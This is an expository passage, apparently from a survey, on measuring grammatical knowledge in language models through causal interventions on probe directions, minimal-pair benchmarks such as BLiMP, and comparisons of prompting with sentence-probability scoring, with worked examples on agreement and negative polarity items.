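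A researcher can also reverse a property instead of removing it, by subtracting twice the part of h along θ to give a mirror image. In the example above, (4, 2) becomes (−2, 4), and θ · h changes from 10 to −10. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with eight directions at once and also magnified the result. Their sentences resembled "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where "the officers love" is a relative clause. The verb in the gap is outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, making the gap appear to be inside the clause should shift the prediction towards "are", which agrees with "officers".

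The shift occurred in BERT-base, but only in the middle layers. The probability of the wrong verb, relative to the right one, rose by up to 14 percentage points from an average of 8%. Probes detected the clause boundary accurately in all layers, so probing alone would not have shown where BERT used it. A weaker effect appeared when the directions came from a different type of relative clause, such as "that was welcomed by the employee". BERT's encoding of the boundary is therefore partly shared across types of relative clause.

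In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) changed the whole syntax tree that a structural probe finds in BERT-large's vectors. The blank in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can be "was", if only the dog is falling, or "were", if the boy and the dog both are. They adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe gave the tree for one reading or the other. With a probe for the distance between words in the tree, changing to the tree for the plural reading made plural verbs more likely, as it should if BERT uses the tree. The changes had no consistent effect when they used a probe for each word's depth in the tree, although that probe was also accurate.

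They found no clear effect in a BERT model further trained to answer questions. When they asked who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the model's answer did not reliably follow the altered tree. The model may not have used syntax for such questions, or the method may have missed the information the model used.

### More phenomena and larger models

To compare methods on more phenomena, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned a collection of diagnostic test sets into 29 tasks for interventions. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each item is a pair of grammatical beginnings with different continuations, such as "The author near the senators" (is) and "The authors near the senators" (are). The model processes both, and the researcher copies the second hidden state's value along one direction into the first:

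h₁′ = h₁ + (a · h₂ − a · h₁) a

Here a is a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights scaled to that length. Everything at right angles to a stays the same. The effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds between the two continuations change. If the probabilities of "is" and "are" go from 0.60 and 0.15 to 0.15 and 0.60, the odds go from 4 to 1/4, which is a change by a factor of 16, and the effect is log 16, or about 2.8.

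For the largest model, the average effect was 3.4 with a probe's direction and 0.01 with a random one. The average covers all tasks and layers, using the most effective position in each layer. An effect of 3.4 changes the odds by a factor of about 30, so probes often find directions that affect the output.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the 1-billion-parameter model handles the negative polarity item "any", which can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not the same sentence beginning with "The". Information about "No" passed through "that" in early layers and "has" in middle layers before it reached "landed". Early in training, the information moved more directly, and the steps through "that" and "has" appeared later, in distinct stages.

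The best recent evidence on number in larger models comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a hidden state with a few active features from a very large set. An autoencoder learns these features without labels, so researchers don't have to specify a property in advance. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from the subject in phrases like "the men in the park", Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs. Features for the singular had less effect. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. Some other features in Pythia-70M marked plural nouns, but altering them did not affect the verb.

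Researchers have also used interventions to study more complex grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studied seven constructions in Pythia-6.9B in which a word fills a gap later in the sentence, as "who" fills the gap after "of" in "who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the study found evidence of a representation common to all seven, to which frequent constructions such as questions contributed more than rare ones. The effects were stronger when the two sentences in an intervention were both about animate things or both about inanimate things, so the representation was not purely grammatical.

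### Damage to other information

Removing 738 of 768 dimensions is bound to destroy more than one property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its word prediction. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for the type of link in the syntax tree, so removing the link type had also destroyed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared the original method with more precise ones. The simplest, mean projection, removes one direction per label: the difference between the mean vector for that label and the mean for all the others. This is essentially the direction of a mass-mean probe. Word accuracy was again 94% before the intervention:

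| Property | Original method, target | Original method, random | Mean projection, target | Mean projection, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link in the tree | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT used them. With mean projection, random removal had almost no effect, while targeted removal clearly did harm. LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use, gave the same pattern. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures implied. Removing the type of link lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in Elazar and colleagues' study.

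Another check is to make a change that should have no effect. Lasri and colleagues found separate number directions for nouns and verbs, then removed the verb directions from the subject noun and the noun directions from the gap. Neither change did much harm, which also shows that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Ravfogel and colleagues tried their intervention on sentences where both nouns had the same number and on sentences with no relative clause, and agreement hardly changed in either case.

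*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a reliability score, 2CS / (C + S), where C is how fully an intervention changes the target property and S is how well it preserves another property. An intervention that does nothing preserves everything but has a C of zero, so its reliability is zero. The score is useful for comparing methods, and *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses it on CausalGym tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But probes measure both C and S, so the score cannot detect damage to a property for which nobody has trained a probe.

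### Finding the direction the model uses

A probe finds the direction that best predicts the researcher's labels, which may not be the one that best controls the model's output. Distributed alignment search instead trains a direction to change the model's prediction. In CausalGym it had by far the largest effects, but it is flexible enough to produce an effect where the model has no relevant mechanism, and it had an effect even on an untrained model.

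Arora and colleagues therefore added a control like the random labels used for probes. They replaced the two continuations with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the real ones. For Pythia-6.9B, the results were:

| Direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
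| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's score can rise after the subtraction because the effect on the arbitrary words is sometimes negative. Much of the trained direction's advantage came from its flexibility, and after the subtraction the probe did better in this model. In the smallest Pythia models, the trained direction still led or roughly tied with the probe.

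### A second copy of the information

If an intervention has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the information. Suppose a hidden state stores a sentence's syntax tree twice, and the probe reads one copy while later layers read the other. Changing the probe's copy would not affect the output, even though the model uses the tree.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found such redundancy in BERT-base. They estimated how much information layer 4's vectors contain about each word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half of the vector contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like the bit), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had contained separate information, the whole would have contained about 4.8.

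To address this, they hid random parts of the vector from the probe during its training, so that it had to learn to use every copy. Interventions with standard depth probes again had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb, but those with the new depth probes had a much larger effect. The new probes also showed that some models with further training used syntax where the earlier method had found no sign of it. The negative result for question answering was therefore at least partly due to the method.

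Researchers can also check whether later layers recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words hidden, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, so BERT had largely recovered the information. Lasri and colleagues did the same check for grammatical number and found that accuracy on agreement fell where later layers did not recover it, which strengthens their evidence that the model uses number.

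Redundancy may also explain a puzzling result in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026), which studied four attention heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to "window", then compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On a scale from 0 (the model treats "window" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "woman" as the subject), the average over 46 sentences fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

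The model may get the subject's identity in another way, as Timkey and Linzen suggest. Or perhaps the four heads mattered early in training but no longer do. Researchers can't test this on GPT-2, because OpenAI hasn't published versions from earlier in its training, but they could test it on the Pythia models.

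## Diagnostic test sets: items built to isolate one contrast

Researchers need to know what a correct answer requires before they can interpret an intervention, a cloze score or a sentence probability. Ordinary text is a poor source of test sentences because most English verbs match the number of the nearest preceding noun, which is usually the subject or happens to have the same number as the subject. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would therefore do well on a random sample of sentences without following the rule that verbs agree with their subjects.

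A diagnostic test set consists of sentences for which the rule being tested and the likely shortcuts give different answers. An ordinary benchmark such as GLUE instead combines several language tasks into one score for ranking systems. A higher score shows that a system has become more useful, but not which ability improved. Because developers usually train a model further on each GLUE task, the score also doesn't show whether the model had that ability beforehand.

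The drawback of a diagnostic set is its artificial mix of sentences, so a model that fails 20% of the items doesn't necessarily make errors in 20% of ordinary sentences.

### From test suites to minimal pairs

Engineers wrote such sets long before neural language models. In the 1990s the European project TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing) compiled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in English, French and German, which developers could use to check hand-written grammars. Another project, FraCaS, produced 346 short inference problems and sorted them by the aspect of meaning they tested, such as quantifiers or plurals.

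Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg applied the idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). They switched verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural and compared the network's probabilities for the two forms. Recurrent networks became less accurate when a noun that differed in number from the subject stood between the subject and the verb. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues point out in *BLiMP* (2019) that this way of making pairs works only for agreement.

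In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated sentence pairs from templates. This let them test rules such as those for "himself" and for negative polarity items by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. The templates' vocabulary had fewer than 200 words.

SyntaxGym, an online platform released in 2020, provides test suites modelled on psycholinguistic experiments. An item can have more than two versions, and a model passes only if its predictions for those versions satisfy all of the item's inequalities, of which there may be one or more. A model that guesses passes an item with two independent inequalities 25% of the time, compared with 50% for an item with one.

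### How researchers build a set

The first step is to choose a contrast and the factors it depends on. In English, a clause that begins with "what" needs a gap, meaning that a phrase is missing from its usual place, while a clause that begins with "that" must not have one. Crossing the two factors gives four sentences, of which the two with a gap come from BLiMP:

| | With a gap | Without a gap |
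|---|---|---|
| what | Brett knew what many waiters find (good) | Brett knew what many waiters find Rose (bad) |
| that | Brett knew that many waiters find (bad) | Brett knew that many waiters find Rose (good) |

Each column is a minimal pair. A model that preferred "that" to "what" would pass every pair without a gap and fail every pair with one, so a set with only one kind of pair could not detect the shortcut. The models in the BLiMP paper roughly fit this pattern, mostly succeeding when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed but failing when it had a gap it should not have. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the successes did not come from a general rule linking "what" to its gap.

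Next, a program fills a template with words. BLiMP's vocabulary has over 3,000 entries, and each entry lists features such as whether a noun is plural or whether a verb takes an object. The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

The researcher also has to balance length and word frequency. BLiMP's pairs have equal length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. Some pairs contain the same words in a different order, which balances frequency exactly. Others, such as "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", don't balance it, because "disturbing" and "boasting" differ in frequency. Adding more pairs helps correct for this difference only if the wrong word is not consistently the rarer one.

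White and Arase (2026) tested the effect of word frequency directly in *FreqBLiMP*. They generated three sets of new pairs from all of BLiMP's templates, one each with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The last step is to check the items with speakers. For BLiMP, 20 people judged five pairs from each group, and Warstadt and colleagues kept a group only if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five, which excluded two groups. In the remaining 67, the majority chose the intended sentence for 96.4% of the pairs, while individual people chose it 88.6% of the time. However, the pairs checked in these groups were only 335 of 67,000, or 0.5%.

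Checking minimal pairs with a language model instead of human judges saves money but can miss more of the doubtful pairs. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared three recent models with human judges on BLiMP and on a set in Quebec French. In 19 of the 348 English pairs for which individual judgments are public, no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. When the models had to choose the better sentence of each pair, they detected 9% to 20% of these doubtful pairs. A single human judge detected 47%, although most of the pairs that one judge rejected were fine.

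The models also rejected good pairs, and these tended to be harder for other models. Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their main filter. Ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that people supported but Gemini rejected than on pairs that both accepted. Deleting everything Gemini rejected raised the open models' accuracy by 5.6 points. A likely reason, which the study did not test, is that all these models learned from similar text and so make similar mistakes. A benchmark filtered this way would make language models look more like people than they are.

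### BLiMP's twelve phenomena

BLiMP's 67 groups cover 12 phenomena. For each phenomenon, the table gives an example pair, with the acceptable sentence first, and the accuracy of two models and of individual people, as reported in the original paper. The 5-gram model is a simple baseline that predicts each word from the four before it. GPT-2 is the version with 774 million parameters.

| Phenomenon (number of groups) | Example | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
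|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement (2) | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Argument structure (9) | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Binding (7) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Control and raising (5) | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5% | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| Determiner-noun agreement (8) | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
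| Ellipsis (2) | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Filler-gap (7) | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Irregular forms (2) | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Island effects (8) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
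| Negative polarity items (7) | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers (4) | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Subject-verb agreement (6) | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| All pairs (67) | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Later papers, including *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, often count 13 phenomena. The extra one appears to be "S-selection", which concerns the kinds of noun that a verb's meaning allows. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* lists two groups about animate subjects under this label, whereas the original paper treats such restrictions as part of argument structure.

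GPT-2 performed close to human level on all three kinds of agreement and was furthest behind people on quantifiers, irregular forms and islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot be moved. The 5-gram model did poorly, which suggests that combinations of neighbouring words are not enough to solve BLiMP as a whole.

Comparing groups within a phenomenon can also rule out particular shortcuts. A model that had only learned which determiners and verbs go with nouns ending in "-s" would fail on irregular plurals such as "men". GPT-2 was less than 1.3 points worse on irregular nouns than on regular ones, so it does not depend on the ending. But it was 22 points worse at subject-verb agreement when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb.

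Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a high score on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. They suggest testing, for example, whether models extend a pattern to invented words.

### How scores have changed

Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers published up to July 2025. The average score was 72%, but the best model matched or exceeded individual people in 7 of the 11 categories they report. Median scores were above 85% for agreement and below 75% for binding, argument structure, control and raising, negative polarity items, quantifiers and islands, which all depend more on meaning or complex structure. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others.

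Larger models generally scored higher in this collection, but the improvement seems to stop early. Four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, had almost the same accuracy. White and Arase tested seven newer models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with up to 72 billion parameters. None had been trained to follow instructions. They averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP, slightly below GPT-2's score in 2019.

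These models are unlikely to know less English grammar than GPT-2, so the score has probably stopped measuring differences in grammatical knowledge. One reason may be that a sentence's probability still depends on its words and message, particularly in loosely matched pairs. The same models often do better when researchers score the pairs another way (see the results for direct questions below).

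### Other languages

*BLiMP-RO* (2026), which adds a Romanian set, surveys similar sets for many languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian. Some sets, such as the Chinese CLiMP, start from the English one. CLiMP uses a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary but covers only nine phenomena, because Mandarin words change their form much less than English words do. The Japanese set takes its pairs from the linguistics literature, and the Irish set uses hand-written pairs.

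MultiBLiMP (2025) covers the most languages, with over 128,000 pairs across 101 of them. A program generated the pairs from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with annotated grammatical structure. This made the scale possible, but the set covers only agreement, and no speakers checked the pairs.

MultiBLiMP is the source of 77% of the agreement results that Graichen and colleagues collected outside the English benchmarks. They estimate that, across all their results outside those benchmarks, accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much digital text and software a language has. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set on negative polarity items and similar words, confirms MultiBLiMP's earlier finding that models do best when their training data is balanced across languages.

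In contrast to the plateau in English, *QFrBLiMP* (2025) found that accuracy in Quebec French kept rising with model size, up to about 72 billion parameters. But some answers in its key are debatable. The key requires a plural verb with "la majorité des amis de Pierre" ("the majority of Pierre's friends"), yet Tang and Qu report that half of the judges preferred the singular, probably because both are in use.

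### Tests of meaning

To test knowledge of meaning, researchers have often used natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE benchmark includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 such sentence pairs, labelled by phenomenon, such as negation, quantifiers or world knowledge. Researchers can use the labels to see where a system with a good overall score fails.

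In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested whether models rely on shared words to judge if one sentence follows from another. In ordinary inference data, the second sentence is more likely to follow from the first if they share many words. In their test set, HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the inference is valid only half of the time. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". After training on a large inference data set, BERT was about 84% accurate on ordinary items from it. On HANS, BERT nearly always answered that the inference was valid, so it failed most of the items with invalid inferences.

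This failure mainly reflects what BERT learned from the inference data, which contained few examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The shortcut largely disappeared after McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores word order, which clearly affected its predictions in Ettinger's role-reversal test.

The same problem affects any test that requires extra training. Warstadt and colleagues argue that when a classifier is trained to judge acceptability, researchers cannot distinguish what the language model had already learned from what it learned during that training. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because they require no extra training.

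### Shortcuts, averages and faulty answers

Templates can introduce new shortcuts. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for often producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. If all pairs in a group have nearly the same structure, 1,000 of them are not much more informative about the rule than a few dozen.

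A simple way to look for shortcuts is to test a model that counts short word sequences and cannot represent sentence structure. *BLiMPPI* used this approach to study 14 language models. Of the factors it examined, the best predictor of the models' success on an item was how easily such counts could solve it. This doesn't prove that the models relied on familiar word sequences, since the items that counts solve easily may be easier for other reasons.

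White and Arase provide more direct evidence by making the word combinations unfamiliar. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, were absent from a large collection of American English. In the version with very rare words, 86.3% were absent, but the seven models' average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower. Most of the models' success therefore can't come from having seen these particular words together.

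The average changed little, but accuracy on individual groups changed a lot. Accuracy on one group of passive sentences was an average of 14.1 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. In one such pair, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is good and "Splicers weren't flounced" is bad, because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. A model has to know this about the particular verb, whereas agreement is visible in the word endings. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points on sentences with a misleading noun inside a relative clause, perhaps because rare words have fewer strong associations that could mislead the model.

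Some of the losses reflect faulty or unclear items. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. In the groups where models did worse with rare words, people did too. When they made a choice, they picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The share of pairs they couldn't decide on rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. After White and Arase removed the pairs without clear human support, the models' loss on these groups shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

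The overall BLiMP score also depends on how many groups each phenomenon has. Argument structure has nine and pronoun agreement has two, so argument structure counts four and a half times as much, although nobody claims it is that much more important. Scores for each phenomenon are more informative, but only 11 of the 25 papers with BLiMP results in the review by Graichen and colleagues reported them.

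BLiMP's coverage is also limited because it only includes rules that two sentences of equal length can illustrate. Ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) normally makes a sentence shorter, so BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it, which may explain the high scores on ellipsis. BLiMP also has few rare words, and *LongTail-Swap* (2025) concludes that it is unsuitable for testing how models handle them.

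Errors in the answer key limit how high a meaningful score can be. In the 348 pairs that Tang and Qu used, a model that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the human majority only about 94.5% of the time. Their three models agreed with the majority in 93.7% to 95.3% of cases when choosing between the two sentences. The test can therefore no longer distinguish these models from one another or from a model that always follows the answer key. The human score also depends on how it is measured. The usual figure of 88.6% is for individuals, who sometimes make careless mistakes, whereas in the same data the majority vote of five people agreed with the other judges 93.4% of the time.

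Finally, a model may have seen the test during training, since BLiMP has been on the web since 2019. GPT-2 is older than BLiMP, so its score cannot come from memory. For newer models, researchers can compare accuracy on old items with accuracy on new ones from the same templates. Six of seven models were less accurate on White and Arase's new pairs with common words, and the median drop across all seven was 1.6 points. The losses occurred in a few groups, and differences in how the researchers generated the sentences could explain them. Memorisation therefore seems to contribute little to scores based on sentence probability. It could matter more for direct questions, because the published files mark which sentence is good.

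### Asking models for a judgment

Many companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to sentences, so researchers have to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, or which of two sentences is better. Access to some models has also become more limited. Two days before a conference accepted *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, OpenAI removed access to some of the probabilities of one of its models.

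In that study, Hu and Levy compared asking models direct questions with measuring the probabilities they assign to sentences. They tested six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three versions of Google's Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. They used 345 sentence pairs adapted from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each pair, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked the model about each sentence separately, and asked it which of the two was better. They used three wordings for the questions.

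Comparing the two sentences' probabilities gave the best results on grammar. Asking the model about both sentences together worked better than asking about each one separately, at least for models that did better than chance. Probabilities still gave better results when the question presented both sentences, so their advantage is not only that comparing two sentences is easier. The answers matched the probabilities less closely as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a direct question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

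The best-known dispute about such questions began with a 2023 study by Dentella, Günther and Leivada, *Systematic testing of three Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 800 answers per model. The models did better than chance on the grammatical sentences but worse than chance on the ungrammatical ones, and they often changed their answers. The 80 people who took the same test did much better.

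A tendency to say "yes" produces this pattern whatever a model knows. A model that always answers "yes" gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong, and scores 50% overall. The results therefore show that these models gave unreliable judgments, but not whether the cause was poor knowledge of grammar or a tendency to say "yes".

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues retested the same sentences. They wrote a partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities within each pair, and the models scored close to 100%. They also gave the models instructions more like those given to the human participants. According to Tang and Qu, the models' answers matched the intended labels more often than people's did. Hu and colleagues argued that many of the supposed human errors reflect real differences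 in what speakers accept.

Leivada and colleagues objected to scoring models on pairs in response to this retest. The two sides were partly measuring different abilities. Dentella and colleagues measured whether a model can classify a single sentence when asked, while Hu and colleagues measured whether it assigns a higher probability to the better of two sentences. Neither result alone establishes what the models knew about grammar.

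Newer models give different results. White and Arase asked ten open models whether each sentence in their new pairs was grammatically acceptable. A model passed a pair if "yes" was more probable for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a general tendency to answer "yes" did not lower its score. The table compares these results with those from sentence probability for some of the models. "Tuned" marks the instruction-tuned versions.

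| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The question was almost useless for the smallest model, in line with the earlier finding, but it gave better results than sentence probability for the larger ones. Relying on a single method can be misleading. The tuned version of Gemma-4-31B seems to know little grammar when measured by sentence probability, but it gave the best answers of all to the question. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of an isolated sentence partly reflects the style of a conversation. Putting "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence raised the tuned Gemma model's score by probability from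 58.9% to 66.2%.

The form of the question still matters for the most recent models. Tang and Qu also had their three models rate each BLiMP sentence separately on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings agreed with the human majority in 81% to 90% of pairs, compared with about 94% to 95% when the models chose between the two sentences. Ties may explain part of the difference, because a pair with equal ratings counted as a rejection of the intended sentence.

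Accuracy can also vary with the language and the construction. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate English and Norwegian sentences. GPT-4 was 100% accurate on English sentences with a "parasitic" gap, such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where "report" is the object of both verbs. On questions where one phrase belongs to two joined clauses, such as "What did John buy and Mary sell?", it scored 83% in English but 29% in Norwegian.

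*Explain-then-Process* (2025) found that models that explain their reasoning before they answer often begin by paraphrasing the sentences, which can remove the contrast being tested. One of its examples is "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes", which is good, and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes", which is not. The sentences differ just in the position of "only", so a loose paraphrase can easily turn the bad sentence into a good one.

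## The same phenomenon measured by several methods

Most studies of grammar in language models use a single scoring method, so it is hard to know how much their conclusions depend on that choice. Two studies from the BERT era each applied several methods to one area of English grammar. *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao et al., 2019) tested negative polarity items, and *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb et al., 2020) tested relative clauses. In both studies, a model could do very well by one method and poorly by another.

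### Eight sentences with "ever" and "often"

A negative polarity item (NPI) such as "any" or "ever" needs a licensor, a word or construction that permits it. "Not" is a licensor, so "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is grammatical but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The NPI must also be within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor affects. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is ungrammatical because "any" is outside the scope of the negation.

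Linguists do not agree on what all licensors have in common. One popular theory is that they allow inferences from the general to the specific. "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", whereas "I have been to France" does not imply "I have been to Paris". But this theory does not cover questions or "only", which also permit NPIs.

Warstadt and colleagues used templates to generate 136,000 sentences with "any" and "ever". The sentences covered nine environments: "not", "no", "only", adverbs such as "rarely", quantifiers such as "every", conditionals, superlatives, direct questions and embedded questions. In all of these except direct questions, the sentences came in sets of eight that varied three features. This set is for embedded questions:

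| Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery | yes |
| yes | yes | no | Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery | no |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery | yes |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery | yes |
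| no | yes | yes | Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery | no |
| no | yes | no | Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery | no |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery | yes |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery | yes |

"Whether" is the licensor. "That" replaces it, and "often" replaces "ever". The scope column records whether "ever" or "often" is inside the clause after "whether" or "that".

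Each set contains five minimal pairs, and the two sentences in a pair differ in one feature and in acceptability. One pair contrasts "whether" with "that", and one contrasts the two positions of "ever". In the other three, the unacceptable sentence has "ever" where the acceptable one has "often". A model that always rated sentences with "ever" lower would therefore get these three pairs right even if it had learned nothing about licensors.

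To check the labels, 20 people rated each of 500 sentences on a scale from 1 to 6. With ratings of 4 or more counted as "acceptable", people agreed with the intended labels 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 87.3% for "ever" but only 78.3% for "any", probably because "any" has another use that needs no negation, as in "Any child can do it". The labels were most doubtful for the quantifier sentences, such as "Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children", which was supposed to be good. A majority of raters accepted only 55% of the supposedly good quantifier sentences, so a model with a perfect score on the quantifier set would match the templates' labels better than it matched English speakers' judgments.

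### Five scores for one model

The main model was BERT-large. For three of the five methods, Warstadt and colleagues trained it further to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. They then measured how often it labelled single sentences correctly, how often it labelled both sentences of a minimal pair correctly, and how often it merely gave the better sentence of a pair a higher probability of being acceptable.

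The fourth method was a cloze test, which used BERT's ordinary word predictions and needed no further training. The fifth was probing, in which each probe had to predict one of the three features in the table: whether the sentence has a licensor, whether it has an NPI, and whether the NPI or its replacement is in scope. None of these features is enough by itself to decide whether a sentence is acceptable.

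For comparison, they also trained classifiers on a "bag of words", which combines the vectors of a sentence's words without recording their order.

### The Matthews correlation

Accuracy is a poor measure for single sentences here, because five of the eight sentences in each set are acceptable. A classifier that always answers "acceptable" would be right 62.5% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues instead report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

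MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects. The result is 1 if every label is right, −1 if every label is wrong, and 0 if the labels are unrelated to the correct answers. A classifier that always answers "acceptable" scores 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero.

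A crude rule can produce a high correlation. Suppose a classifier rejects every sentence that contains "ever". In the set above, it correctly accepts four sentences, correctly rejects three, and wrongly rejects the first. The correlation is (4 × 3 − 0 × 1) / √(4 × 5 × 3 × 4) = 12/√240, or about 0.77, although the classifier ignores licensors.

When Warstadt and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the same environment, the correlation reached 1.0. They then trained it on eight environments and tested it on the ninth, to test whether it had learned something general about NPIs. The correlation stayed above 0.9 for environments such as conditionals and "not", but dropped to 0.58 for direct questions.

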